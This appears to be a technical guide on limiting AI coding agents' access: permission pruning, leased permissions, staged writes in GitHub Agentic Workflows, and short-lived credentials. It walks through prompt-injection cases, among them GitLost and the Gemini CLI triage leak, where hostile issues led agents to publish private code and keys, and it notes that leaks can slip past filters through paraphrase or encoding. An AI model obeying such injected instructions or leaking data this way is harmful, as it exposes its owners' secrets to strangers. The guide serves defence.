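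Aletheia, their program, first has a language model translate the file into a list of permissions, each an operation on a named resource. It runs the agent on a task in a sandbox that allows the whole list. Then it removes one permission, restores the project to its original state, and runs the same task again with the rule file unchanged. The removed permission counts as unnecessary if three things are true:

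- The result of the full run passes the task's functional tests.
- The result of the restricted run passes them too.
- The restricted sandbox really did allow less than the full one.

The third condition is needed because permissions overlap. Removing the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. Checking a file that lists *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, and Aletheia flags the file if even one permission is unnecessary.

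In the evaluation, GPT-5.5 had to rename a function without changing its behaviour. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each harmless file took it 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive because the test used the same small task for every file. Renaming a function requires almost no access, so a request to upload an archive to another machine stands out. An attack that used only permissions the task needs, such as one that adds a flaw to the file with the renamed function, would leave no unneeded permission to remove. Shi and colleagues also caution that an optional but legitimate step looks the same as a malicious one, and that an agent's failure without a permission does not prove the task needs it, since agents sometimes fail for other reasons.

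The method is useful beyond rule files. The example organisation could replay 20 old issues and see which fixes still pass the tests with fewer permissions. Removing the 80 grants one at a time would take 81 runs per issue, and would show only whether each grant is dispensable while the other 79 remain. If two grants can substitute for each other, both look unnecessary, but deleting both breaks the task. Running each issue once with only the two proposed grants is better. If the fix passes, the other 78 can all be removed together, at least for that issue.

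### Elastic least privilege

Even a carefully tested fixed set of permissions will be too narrow for some jobs and too broad for others. Parkinson and colleagues propose adjusting the set as the agent works. The agent permanently holds a small baseline and can request more permissions within an envelope set by its owner. Each extra permission expires when its lease ends. A ceiling above the envelope forbids some operations and combinations outright, including all three Rule of Two properties together. The ceiling takes into account permissions the agent held earlier in the session, because the agent retains a file's contents after giving up access to it.

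Extra permissions draw on a budget that refills over time. Their cost per minute is

*s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all the extra permissions held.

*w* is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches the ceiling, from 1.5 with one of the three forbidden properties to 3 with two. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows with each recent request. The agent sees these charges before it chooses a tool, and can return a permission early to stop them.

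Their worked example resembles the running one. It has 50 repositories, 48 of them private, and a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units per minute. An agent fixing a public repository reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then holds read and write access for six minutes at 14 units per minute, which uses 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another session, a hostile issue contains instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks the ninth, and the ceiling blocks the pull request that would have published their code.

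In that example, the ceiling stopped the leak, and the budget did much less. The budget limits how long the agent holds extra permissions, but copying a repository takes seconds. The simulated agent held permissions for all eight repositories at once, and each kept drawing on the budget. By the same formulas, an agent that copied each repository in ten seconds and then returned the permission could read all 48 in about eight minutes. Parkinson and colleagues say that the budget limits exposure, not harm, and that anything irreversible belongs under the ceiling or needs approval for each use.

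Their guarantees hold only if every route passes through the component that issues permissions and somebody labels the tools correctly. A forgotten password inside a tool breaks the first requirement. An attacker can also exhaust the budget to block legitimate work, or infer from the prices which repositories are sensitive.

The proposal has not been fully tested, and the figures above come from a short simulation with invented settings. There is some evidence for one part of it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios on eight models, with and without each tool's privilege and cost in its description. Including this information cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the agents mainly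 tried the ordinary tools first and then escalated anyway. Price labels are therefore worth having because they take almost no effort to add, but the limits still have to be enforced.

### How common excess access is

Most figures on agents with too much access come from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, run in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security body. In it, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). 33% said agents sometimes inherit access meant for a human or another system, and 19% said they often do. Only 18% said that an agent's access typically depends on the agent's own permissions.

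Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that a second survey from the same month, with 418 responses, found that 82% of organisations had agents they did not know about. Token commissioned and paid for that survey, and also helped with the questions. If the figure is roughly right, many organisations cannot complete even the first step of an inventory.

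The 74% figure is also limited because it only records agreement with a statement. Nobody compared what the agents could do with what they did, so the figure doesn't show how large the excess is or whether it includes anything dangerous. The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. 57% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents' access was appropriately scoped, so if everybody answered both questions, at least 31% held both views. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), states that 85% use agents in production, although 18% had said that they used no agents at all.

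For older kinds of software, Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. An unused permission may still be necessary, since on-call staff may go months without restarting a service. Even so, these numbers make the respondents' general impression believable, because agents often inherit accounts like these.

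### When the cut goes too deep

Removing permissions can also cause problems. Without access to the private library, the agent fails to fix the login or produces a worse fix that works around the missing code. If it has to ask for each extra permission, the requests pile up and people stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a person who approves nearly every request provides little protection.

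Narrow permissions also take time to set up. Half of Baron's respondents estimated that building and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes a day or more, and another third did not know. After repeated job failures, an engineer is tempted to reuse an existing broad role, which is how the example agent got the on-call role. Permissions mostly accumulate because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, people notice a blocked task much sooner than a surplus permission.

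A refusal should name the missing operation and resource so that the engineer can grant that one permission instead of a whole role. OpenAI similarly advises telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Parkinson and colleagues would use the log of requests to correct the baseline. Their system proposes adding a permission if the agent has needed it in a set share of its recent tasks, and removing one that goes unused for a review period. The owner decides in both cases, because a series of reasonable additions can produce a broad role again.

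A permission that is often needed may still be unsafe to hold permanently. If half of all bug reports involved the private library, a permission list based on the log would give the triage agent permanent read access to it. The owner should refuse, because that agent reads strangers' issues and its comments are public.

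## Separating the identity that reads from the identity that writes

The triage agent in the example now needs to read one repository and propose changes to it. If the process that reads strangers' issues also holds the write credential, an attacker can use a hostile issue to exploit both its read and write access. Engineers therefore use separate identities for reading and writing, but how much this helps depends on where they keep the write credential.

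### Three designs under attack

In the simplest design, one agent holds a read token and a write token and picks whichever the next step needs. This prevents some accidents, because a deletion sent with the read token by mistake will fail. The logs also show which identity made each request. This design does not stop an attacker who controls the agent, because the attacker can pick the write token.

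A second design splits reading and writing between two agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They don't define the roles, but the names suggest that one agent assigns the work, another gathers information and a third makes changes. In the example, a Reader would study the issue and the code, then tell an Actuator which label to add and which edits to propose. Only the Actuator would hold the write token, and it would never open the stranger's issue.

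The stranger's instructions can still reach the Actuator if the Reader passes on prose. The Actuator is also a language model and may follow them, much as a Slack message from Anthropic's incident agent was enough to get another agent to change code. Fooling both agents is harder than fooling one, but perhaps not much harder if they run on the same model, because wording that fools one may well fool the other. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but those approvals provide less protection if the agents share a model and read the same text.

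The handoff is much safer if the Reader can send only structured data, such as an issue number and a label from a fixed list. But an Actuator that only carries out such requests doesn't need a language model. An ordinary program is cheaper and isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. Replacing the Actuator with a program gives the third design, the staged write, in which the agent records a proposed change as structured data and a separate program checks it before applying it. That program's service account, like any other, can have exactly the permissions the code uses.

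| Design | Credentials in the process that reads the issue | Worst change an attacker can make in the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, two credentials | Read and write | Anything the write token allows, including editing workflows and closing every issue |
| Two agents with a handoff in prose | Read | The same, if the Actuator believes the Reader |
| One agent with staged writes | Read | A misleading comment, some wrong labels and a bad pull request that waits for review |

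The table covers only changes. In all three designs, a compromised agent can still read everything its read token gives it access to, and can put what it has read into any comment it is allowed to post.

### The three layers of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Levi's team tested, is a detailed public example of staged writes. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub moved it out of preview on 28 October 2026 and offers it on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Users describe a task in plain English in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow.

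GitHub's *Under the hood* sets out the threat model. It assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse legitimate channels. The defences have three layers:

- The substrate layer consists of the runner's virtual machine, its operating system, the software that runs containers (isolated compartments for programs), and three trusted containers. One of these is a network firewall, one is a proxy that keeps the model service's key away from the agent, and one is a gateway that starts the MCP servers.
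- The configuration layer determines which components start, how they connect and which token each one receives.
- The planning layer divides a run into stages and sets the permissions of each stage and the data it may pass to the next.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the substrate's guarantees hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container, unless the firewall, gateway, container software, operating system or hardware has a vulnerability. Each layer limits the damage from failures in the layers above it, but not in the layers below it. For example, the planning layer offers no protection if somebody gives the agent a token with too many permissions.

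### How a request becomes a change

Suppose the agent wants to comment on the stranger's report about the login page. The request passes through a series of jobs.

1. A first job checks whether whoever triggered the workflow may do so. Another cleans the issue's text. It disables @mentions, converts HTML tags, removes links to untrusted sites and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte. This does not remove instructions in ordinary English.
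2. The agent job runs with read permissions only. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) states the requirement as permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, …} = ∅ at every moment of the run. In words, the agent's permissions and the set of write permissions have nothing in common. GitHub has a program that checks this by reading the compiled workflow.
3. The agent calls a tool named add_comment. The tool checks that the request has the right fields and adds one line to a file. It then reports success, although nothing has happened on GitHub yet.
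4. When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file to GitHub's artifact storage. The write jobs may not take requests by any other route, such as a shared folder or a network connection, because artifact storage controls access and reveals tampering.
5. A detection job downloads the requests, any code changes and the original prompt. It asks a language model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. The job has no write permissions, and its only result is pass or fail. A fail ends the workflow before anything reaches GitHub.
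6. A write job checks the request again and posts the comment.

The write jobs that add comments, create issues and add labels each have a single permission, "issues: write". The job that opens pull requests needs two, one for the code and one for the pull request. These permissions are still broader than the tasks, since "issues: write" also allows closing or rewriting any issue in the repository. The comment job's fixed code limits it to posting a comment, so the agent must have no way to alter that code.

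The detection job is the weakest of these steps. By default it uses the same model as the agent and reads text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. GitHub lets teams add conventional scanners that look for passwords or known types of flaws. A detector that misses an attack cannot do much harm on its own, because it can only let through requests that must still pass the fixed checks.

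### Limits on the type and number of writes

A workflow's author lists the kinds of write the agent may request and sets a maximum for each. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives the defaults, which differ a lot in what they would let an attacker do.

| Type of write | Default maximum per run | What a compromised agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a comment | 1 | Publish text |
| Add labels | 5 calls | Misdirect the people who handle issues |
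| Open a pull request | 1 | Propose a flaw and hope that the reviewer misses it |
| Close pull requests | 10 | Disrupt other people's contributions |
| Merge a pull request (experimental) | 1 | Change the code, if the configured policy checks pass |
| Start another workflow | 3 | Use whatever permissions that workflow has |
| Start a session of Copilot's coding agent | 1 | Pass instructions to another agent |

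The last three rows are indirect routes, like O'Hara's, so the permission inventory must include whatever they lead to. GitHub warns that some configured outputs can publish content or merge pull requests automatically, so "staged" output may take effect without a person looking at it. The triage agent needs only the first three rows.

The write program runs up to six checks in a fixed order before calling GitHub. It checks the request's structure, then the number of requests. It cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites, checks the target repository and resolves references to other items. A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub. If the agent exceeds the maximum for one type of request, the program rejects all of its requests of that type, so an agent that asks to post 50 comments where one is allowed posts none. Other failures usually stop only the faulty request.

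The program also has to control where each write goes, or the agent could trick it into misusing its write access (the confused deputy problem). By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and the program takes the issue's number from GitHub's own record of the event. The agent can choose a different issue only if the workflow's author has allowed any target. Writes to other repositories fail unless the workflow's author has listed each repository by its exact name.

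GitHub describes a less obvious version of the same problem, in which the agent can create files in the workspace from which a more privileged component later pushes code. The agent could plant a folder that looks like a copy of a different repository and so mislead that component. GitHub addresses this by consulting the compiler's own list of folders first and checking the target against the allowed repositories before any push. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that the agent still determines the content that is pushed.

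Staging makes some work harder. An agent cannot push an edit, see the pipeline fail and use the result to try again. It also cannot learn the number of an issue it has just requested, so GitHub provides placeholder numbers that the write program fills in later. Agents can make one request depend on another, but if the first succeeds and the second fails, nothing undoes the first. Direct write access would make all of this easier, and may be a reasonable choice for an agent that reads only trusted material in a disposable test environment.

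### What GitHub's documentation leaves unprotected

GitHub acknowledges that a compromised agent can still write plausible but inappropriate content or waste resources within its limits. Anyone who can change the source repository can also rewrite the workflow, so the scheme relies on branch protection and code review. The threat model excludes side channels and covert channels, such as passing on information through the timing of permitted actions.

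The protection against leaked secrets is also partial. Before uploading the agent's files, the job masks any exact matches for the secrets that the workflow uses. This misses a password that somebody left in a source file if it isn't one of those secrets, and it would miss a workflow secret that the agent wrote backwards. Pattern scanners may catch the password in the source file, but GitHub rates them as only moderately effective because they miss unfamiliar formats.

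InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so a workflow's author can bypass them by using either. In strict mode, the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent. Custom jobs are the organisation's own programs, and someone has to review each one as carefully as GitHub's.

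### GitLost and GitHub's response

Levi's demonstration, which Noma named GitLost, did not require any of these limits on writing to fail, because the workflow had permission to post the comment that leaked the private file. The team ran the test in its own repositories, so no outsider lost any data. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the issue included questions about three repositories. The agent published the README files of one private and one public repository, and the third, also public, had no README. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow, so nobody at the organisation had to read the issue first.

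Noma reported its findings to GitHub before publishing them on 6 July 2026, and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when Levi spoke to The Register, and did not respond to The Register's questions. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from a security vendor, reports that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the design flaw still present. The newsletter does not describe the update's contents.

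People disagree about whether GitLost was a flaw in the product. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* adopts the term. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration in its headline. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* gives good support for that view. It explains that a workflow can read other private repositories only if somebody supplies a token or an app's credentials for the purpose, so the default job token could not have reached the private README. Kiteworks likewise stresses that the agent did only what it was authorised to do.

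On the other hand, GitHub's guardrail against this kind of leak failed. Its specification also describes the result of compromising an agent as "read-only access", which could easily lead an engineer to think that a broad read token is safe. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its inputs come from. The organisation created that mismatch when it supplied the token, but the product allowed it and relied only on a persuadable model to prevent a leak.

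Calling the leak a "misconfiguration" therefore identifies the immediate cause but understates the product's share of the blame, because the mistake is easy to make and people had made it before. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how two researchers in May 2025 used an issue in a public repository to make an agent disclose private information through GitHub's MCP server. Withdrawing the broad token stops the leak whoever was at fault, so the dispute matters little to an organisation deciding what to do today.

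### The missing rule

GitHub's checks covered what the agent could read and what it could write, but did not reliably compare the two. We can derive a rule for comparing them by assuming breach.

Call anything the agent can read an item, and any place it can write to a channel. Let *V*(*i*) be the set of people who may see item *i*, and *A*(*c*) the set of people who can see channel *c*. A compromised agent can copy any item it can read into any channel it can write to. Everyone in *A*(*c*) can then see *i*. This discloses nothing improper only if all of them were allowed to see *i* anyway, so the agent's permissions are safe in this respect only if

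*A*(*c*) ⊆ *V*(*i*) for every readable item *i* and every writable channel *c*.

In words, everyone who can see a channel must be allowed to see every item that the agent could put there.

Neither limits on the number of writes nor filters can replace the rule. The body of a single GitHub issue can hold up to 65,000 characters, enough for a long source file, and a password takes only a few dozen. An agent can get past filters by paraphrasing or encoding what it leaks. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula used the same idea in a security model for the US military, in which a program with access to secret files could not write to unclassified ones.

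In the example organisation, the original agent could read 40 repositories and write public comments. Anyone on the internet can see those comments, so everything the agent reads must be public. Of the 40 repositories, 39 break this rule because they are not public. After the cuts, the triage agent can read only one repository, which is public, so it meets the rule.

Agents that work only inside the company need the same check. Suppose an agent can read and comment in all 40 repositories, one of which is public. That makes 1,600 pairs of a repository to read and a repository to comment in. If every employee may see every private repository, only the 39 pairs that join a private repository to public comments break the rule. If each private repository belongs to a separate team, 1,521 pairs break it. The 79 permitted pairs are the 40 in which the agent reads the public repository and the 39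 in which it reads a private repository and comments in the same one.

The login fix needs the private library, so the job that writes the fix must not publish anything, including a pull request in the public repository. The job can instead leave its patch in the library's private repository, where everyone who can see the patch is also allowed to see the library. A person then reads the patch and copies it into a public pull request if it reveals nothing private. This is a deliberate exception to the rule for one patch, with a person responsible for the decision.

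Some channels are easy to miss. The logs of an Actions job in a public repository are public. Branch names and labels are also channels, but narrow ones, since choosing one of eight labels conveys only three bits. The provider of the language model sees everything the agent reads, so the agent should read an item only if the provider is allowed to see it. A channel's audience can also change, because if the organisation later makes a private repository public, all the old comments in it become public too.

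The rule is stricter than necessary if it covers everything an agent could read. A gateway outside the agent could instead record what the agent has actually read in a session, and close each channel whose audience isn't allowed to see all of it. An agent could then answer public questions until it opened a private file, after which it could no longer post in public. This gives the same protection with fewer restrictions, as long as the record is complete and is cleared only when the agent's context and files are cleared too.

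GitHub has moved in this direction. *Under the hood* promised controls based on whether data is public or private, and the October specification lists exposure of private data in public places as a threat. By default, private workflows are not allowed to send data to public destinations. An author can opt out except in strict mode. The workflow in Levi's demonstration ran in a public repository and read a private one, and the specification does not make clear whether the default would cover that case.

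The rule also applies when there is no attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes how developers at more than 300 organisations had coding agents attach screenshots to their proposed changes. The agents put over 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The images included billing records, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. The developers wanted to show the screenshots to their reviewers, but the agents posted them where anyone could see them.

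### Restricting what reaches the agent

Engineers can also limit whose text the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls the search for malicious wording a cat-and-mouse game and describes a filter based instead on who wrote or reviewed the content. By default, in a public repository, the agent's GitHub tools return only content written or approved by owners, members or collaborators.

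That default would have made an attack like GitLost considerably harder, but a triage agent has to read strangers' reports, so the example organisation must lower the threshold for that job. It can keep the default for the job that reads the private library, so that a maintainer must approve an issue before the agent sees it. The maintainer can still miss an instruction in a long bug report.

An agent's stored memory needs similar treatment, because an agent that reads a hostile issue on Monday could store instructions that another job follows on Tuesday. GitHub divides this memory into four levels of trust. A run may read what more trusted runs have stored, but can write only at its own level. In the example, the job that reads the library would not receive the triage agent's notes.

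### Planning and applying changes to the cloud

The same separation suits cloud accounts, because many organisations already describe their infrastructure in files. Terraform, a common tool for this, works in two steps. The plan step compares the files with what exists in the account and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The apply step makes those changes. Only the apply step needs a write role, so the plan step can run with a read role.

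Suppose the login page crashes because its server has too little memory. The fix could go as follows:

1. The agent edits the infrastructure file and opens a pull request. It has no cloud credentials at all.
2. A pipeline job assumes the read role, computes the plan, saves it to a file and records the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. A person reviews the plan and approves that hash.
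4. A different job assumes the write role, checks the hash and applies the saved plan. Terraform refuses the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime.

The agent should not compute the plan itself. The saved plan file is not readable text, so reviewers look at a summary of it, and a compromised agent could pair a harmless summary with a harmful file. The apply job should not compute a fresh plan either, because that plan might include changes nobody has reviewed. On AWS, the write role's trust policy should name only the apply job. The agent must also be unable to edit the workflow that defines that job, or it could write a new one with the same access.

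Terraform files can run code, which leaves a gap in the separation that engineers often overlook. Some features start other programs during the plan step, so a hostile pull request could run code with the read role's permissions. Others run commands during the apply step, on the machine that holds the write role, and the plan's summary does not show what those commands will do. Before either role is used, a fixed check should therefore reject any pull request that adds such a feature or an unapproved plug-in.

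The write role should also be narrow, in case the reviewer makes a mistake. A reviewer can easily miss one database deletion in a plan with 60 changes. If the role that updates the login servers has no permission to delete databases, AWS refuses the deletion even after somebody has approved it. Staging and production need separate write roles for the same reason.

Some cloud tasks don't involve a file, such as restarting a service that hangs, which the agent may want to do immediately. The organisation can offer the restart as a staged write with two fields, the service name and the environment, and a small program that accepts the request only if the environment is staging. The agent can then restart a staging service in seconds without holding a credential that could restart or delete anything else.

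### What a read-only role can expose

A read role cannot change the systems it covers, but it may expose a credential that allows changes. Passwords and keys often end up in source code by accident. Even GitHub had more than 20,000 secret-scanning alerts across 15,000 repositories (GitHub, 2026). An alert marks text that looks like a credential. Some of these credentials will have expired or always been harmless, but a single valid key with write access is enough to make changes. Deleting a password from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, which the Read role also covers.

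If one of the 39 private repositories contains a working deployment key, the separation of identities is undermined, because an agent that can read that repository can deploy even if its own role does not allow it. The organisation should therefore scan the repositories for secrets before granting read access, and replace any key it finds, since an earlier reader may already have copied it.

Cloud roles with "read-only" in their name can grant broad access. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy covers the contents of stored files and database tables as well as lists of what exists. The narrower ViewOnlyAccess policy mostly covers the lists. An agent that only needs to know which servers are running should not be able to download the customer database. A role that allows only the few operations the agent needs is safer than either policy.

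Stored state is another source of leaks. Terraform keeps a record of every resource it manages and its settings, which often include database passwords in plain text. Saved plans can contain these passwords too. The plan job has to read this record but the agent does not, which is another reason to keep the two separate. The rule on readers and channels also applies to the plan. Many teams' pipelines post the plan as a comment on the pull request, and in the example's public repository that would show everyone the layout of the production account.

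A few operations that count as reading also change something. When a program receives a message from an AWS queue, the queue hides that message from other programs for a while, so an agent that looks through a queue of orders could delay the orders. Large queries also cost money and can slow down a database that customers are using.

Error logs from a login page may well contain personal data, such as email addresses, network addresses and sometimes a password that a user typed into the wrong field. Staging logs carry the same risk if somebody copied the production database into staging. An agent that reads such logs has already sent them to the model's provider, even if it never posts anything. For the login crash, the log tool could return only the time, the type of error and the line of code that failed. It should remove everything else in a process that the agent does not control, before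 the agent receives the result.

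## Issuing credentials and keeping them out of the agent's reach

The triage agent still needs one credential to read the public repository and another for the model service. The programs that write on its behalf need their own. Before issuing any of these, the organisation has to decide in whose name the agent acts.

### The agent's own identity or a user's

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes between agents that act for a user and agents that act with no user involved, because a schedule, an alarm or another agent started them. When an agent acts for a user, that user's permissions should limit it. Triage belongs to the second case. A stranger's issue starts the job, but the stranger has no account in the organisation's systems, so the agent runs under its own identity. If an engineer asks the agent to fix the login page, it could act for the engineer.

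The quickest way to arrange that is to give the agent the engineer's own token, or let it assume the engineer's role. AWS warns against this because the agent then has all of the engineer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them took an action. It is better to issue a token that identifies both the engineer and the agent. A service should then allow a request only if both of them are permitted to make it. An agent that instead holds two separate credentials and uses whichever works can do everything that either credential allows, which puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

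| | Agent's own identity | User's credential | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | *A* | *U* | *A* ∩ *U*, if the services enforce it |
| Who appears in the logs | The agent, but not whoever asked | The user, who may have done nothing | Both |
| How to stop the agent | Disable its identity, which stops all its jobs | Revoke the credential, which may also lock out the user | End one user's delegation, or disable the agent |

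OAuth is the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar without learning their password. Token exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, can record that one party is acting on behalf of another. The agent's program sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the engineer and the other the agent. The server returns a new token whose "sub" (subject) field names the engineer and whose "act" (actor) field names the agent. If that agent delegates to a second one, the next token names the second agent as the actor and lists the first inside the same "act" field. Services must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only.

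The standard also allows a token with no "act" field, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the engineer, so the organisation has to require the field. The server's own rules determine what the new token permits, and the standard doesn't require those permissions to be *A* ∩ *U*.

Even a token that names both the engineer and the agent proves only that the engineer delegated something to the agent. If malicious instructions in an issue take control of the agent, the engineer's name appears beside actions the engineer never wanted. Revoking the delegation may also take effect late, because a service that checks only the token's signature will accept the token until it expires.

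### How a pipeline obtains a short-lived cloud credential

A job running under its own identity has to prove that identity to the cloud provider. Many organisations store a permanent cloud key among the pipeline's secrets for this. Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a trust relationship. As InfoQ explains, an administrator tells the cloud in advance which outside identity providers to trust and under what conditions. A GitHub Actions job that needs access to Google Cloud then goes through these steps:

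1. An administrator registers GitHub as an identity provider, sets a condition on which repositories may connect, and allows one repository's jobs to use a particular service account.
2. The workflow's author gives the job the "id-token" permission, as in GitHub's *Configuring OpenID Connect in Google Cloud Platform*. The job asks GitHub for a signed token, which, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines*, uniquely identifies the workflow and its repository.
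3. The job sends this token to Google's Security Token Service. The service checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the token's contents with the administrator's condition.
4. If both checks pass, the service returns a federated token.
5. The job exchanges the federated token for an access token that belongs to the service account. CrewAI, a platform for running agents, documents the same sequence for its own customers.
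6. The job calls Google Cloud with the access token, which lasts an hour in the description that SitePoint's *How to Authenticate AWS Workloads to Google Cloud Without Service Account Keys* gives. Nobody has to store it or replace it.

AWS, which the example organisation uses, combines steps 3 to 5 in one call. It checks GitHub's token against the role's trust policy and returns temporary credentials for the role.

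The condition in step 1 has to be narrow. GitHub signs tokens for all of its users, so a condition that accepted any GitHub token would admit workflows from strangers' repositories. The setup notes of safety-research, a GitHub account, describe two conditions and state that both are necessary. The first admits only the account's own organisation, and the second lets only one repository use the service account. The service account can write to only one storage location for software images.

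Federation can also replace the key for the model service. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* describes how a program on Google Cloud exchanges its Google identity token for an OpenAI access token. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that permanent keys developers had published for services such as Google Maps could silently gain access to Gemini, Google's language model. In response, Google introduced a new type of key tied to a service account and said Gemini would reject standard keys from September 2026.

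GitHub's signed token identifies the workflow to Google's token service, but it does not show what the agent in that workflow has just read. Any program in a job with the "id-token" permission can request this token, including an agent under a stranger's control. The job that exchanges the token for Google credentials should therefore not run the agent. In the example, a separate job could fetch the staging logs, remove the personal data and pass the result to the agent as a file.

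### What a short lifetime achieves

If a thief copies a token at a random moment before it expires, a one-hour token will work for another 30 minutes on average, and a 90-day token for another 45 days.

Short lifetimes matter most for credentials that leak unnoticed. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, whose scanners found about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. Nobody knows how many of them worked, but earlier academic research found that many such secrets stayed valid long after publication. If somebody finds a token in a log a day after it leaked, a one-hour token will have expired, but a 90-day token will still work in 89 cases out of 90, assuming leaks are spread evenly over its life.

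An attacker who controls the agent can use a token as soon as the agent receives it, instead of having to find it later. A shorter token lifetime stops only attacks that take longer than the time left, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can copy a repository or delete a database in seconds.

An attacker may be able to keep a short-lived credential valid for longer. GitHub's job token, for example, works until the job ends, and a hijacked agent can keep the job running. An attacker can also use a short-lived credential to create a permanent one if its permissions include adding keys, users or workflows. Roles for agents should exclude those operations, however quickly the credentials expire.

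### Personal, app and job tokens on GitHub

GitHub accepts several kinds of token, and engineers often choose the personal one because it takes a minute to create.

| | Personal access token | App token | Job token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A person | An app that the organisation has installed | GitHub Actions |
| Coverage | Older type: all repositories open to that person, within broad categories. Newer type: chosen repositories and permissions | Chosen repositories and permissions, within those granted to the app | The workflow's own repository |
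| Lifetime | Up to its owner, and possibly unlimited | One hour | Until the job ends |
| What somebody must store | The token | The app's private key | Nothing |

A personal token gives the agent some or all of a person's access, under that person's name, and may stop working when the person leaves. An app has its own identity and keeps working when staff leave. Its weak point is the private key, which has no expiry date and can produce tokens for every repository where the organisation has installed the app. The key therefore needs more protection than any of the tokens it produces.

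The job token is the safest default, but until June 2026 GitHub Agentic Workflows also required a stored personal token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* announced that the job token is now enough. The workflow's author adds the permission "copilot-requests: write", and the organisation pays for the model directly if its policy allows this. Budgets for individual users no longer apply, because GitHub cannot attribute the cost to a user. An attacker could therefore run up the organisation's bill by opening many issues, and GitHub recommends capping the tokens (units of text) that each run may use.

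The change removes a long-lived secret from many repositories, but the job token still cannot read the private library that the login fix needs. The organisation can create an app, install it only on the library and give it read permission. Before the agent starts, a separate step uses the app's token to download the library, so the agent receives the files and never needs the token. This works only if the step leaves no copy of the token behind.

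### Tokens left on the agent's machine

Google's engineers missed such a copy when they used Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, to triage public issues in the company's own repositories, a task much like that of the agent in the example. According to Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, the engineers saw the danger, so they left the job token out of the agent's environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts) and added a comment that the step handles untrusted input. But an earlier step, which downloads the repository to the runner, also saves the job token by default in the repository's settings file, which the agent could read.

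The saved token could not change code, but it could start other workflows. One of these had permission to write code and would run any version of the code the caller named, including an outsider's. A stranger could therefore have used a public issue to change the main branch of Gemini CLI, from which Google ships the product to users. The mistakes were leaving the token on disk, letting the triage job start workflows, and letting the second workflow write code while running a stranger's.

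Lisichkin's team at Pillar Security demonstrated the full route on copies of the two workflows, so they did not alter the real product. They also loosened the agent's instructions for the test, arguing that instructions are not a security boundary, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how hard it would have been to deceive the original agent. A test on another Google repository with the same kind of workflow is better evidence. There, the agent published a Gemini key and cloud credentials in a public issue, which the researchers immediately blanked. Lisichkin adds that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name but complied with a request that never mentioned secrets.

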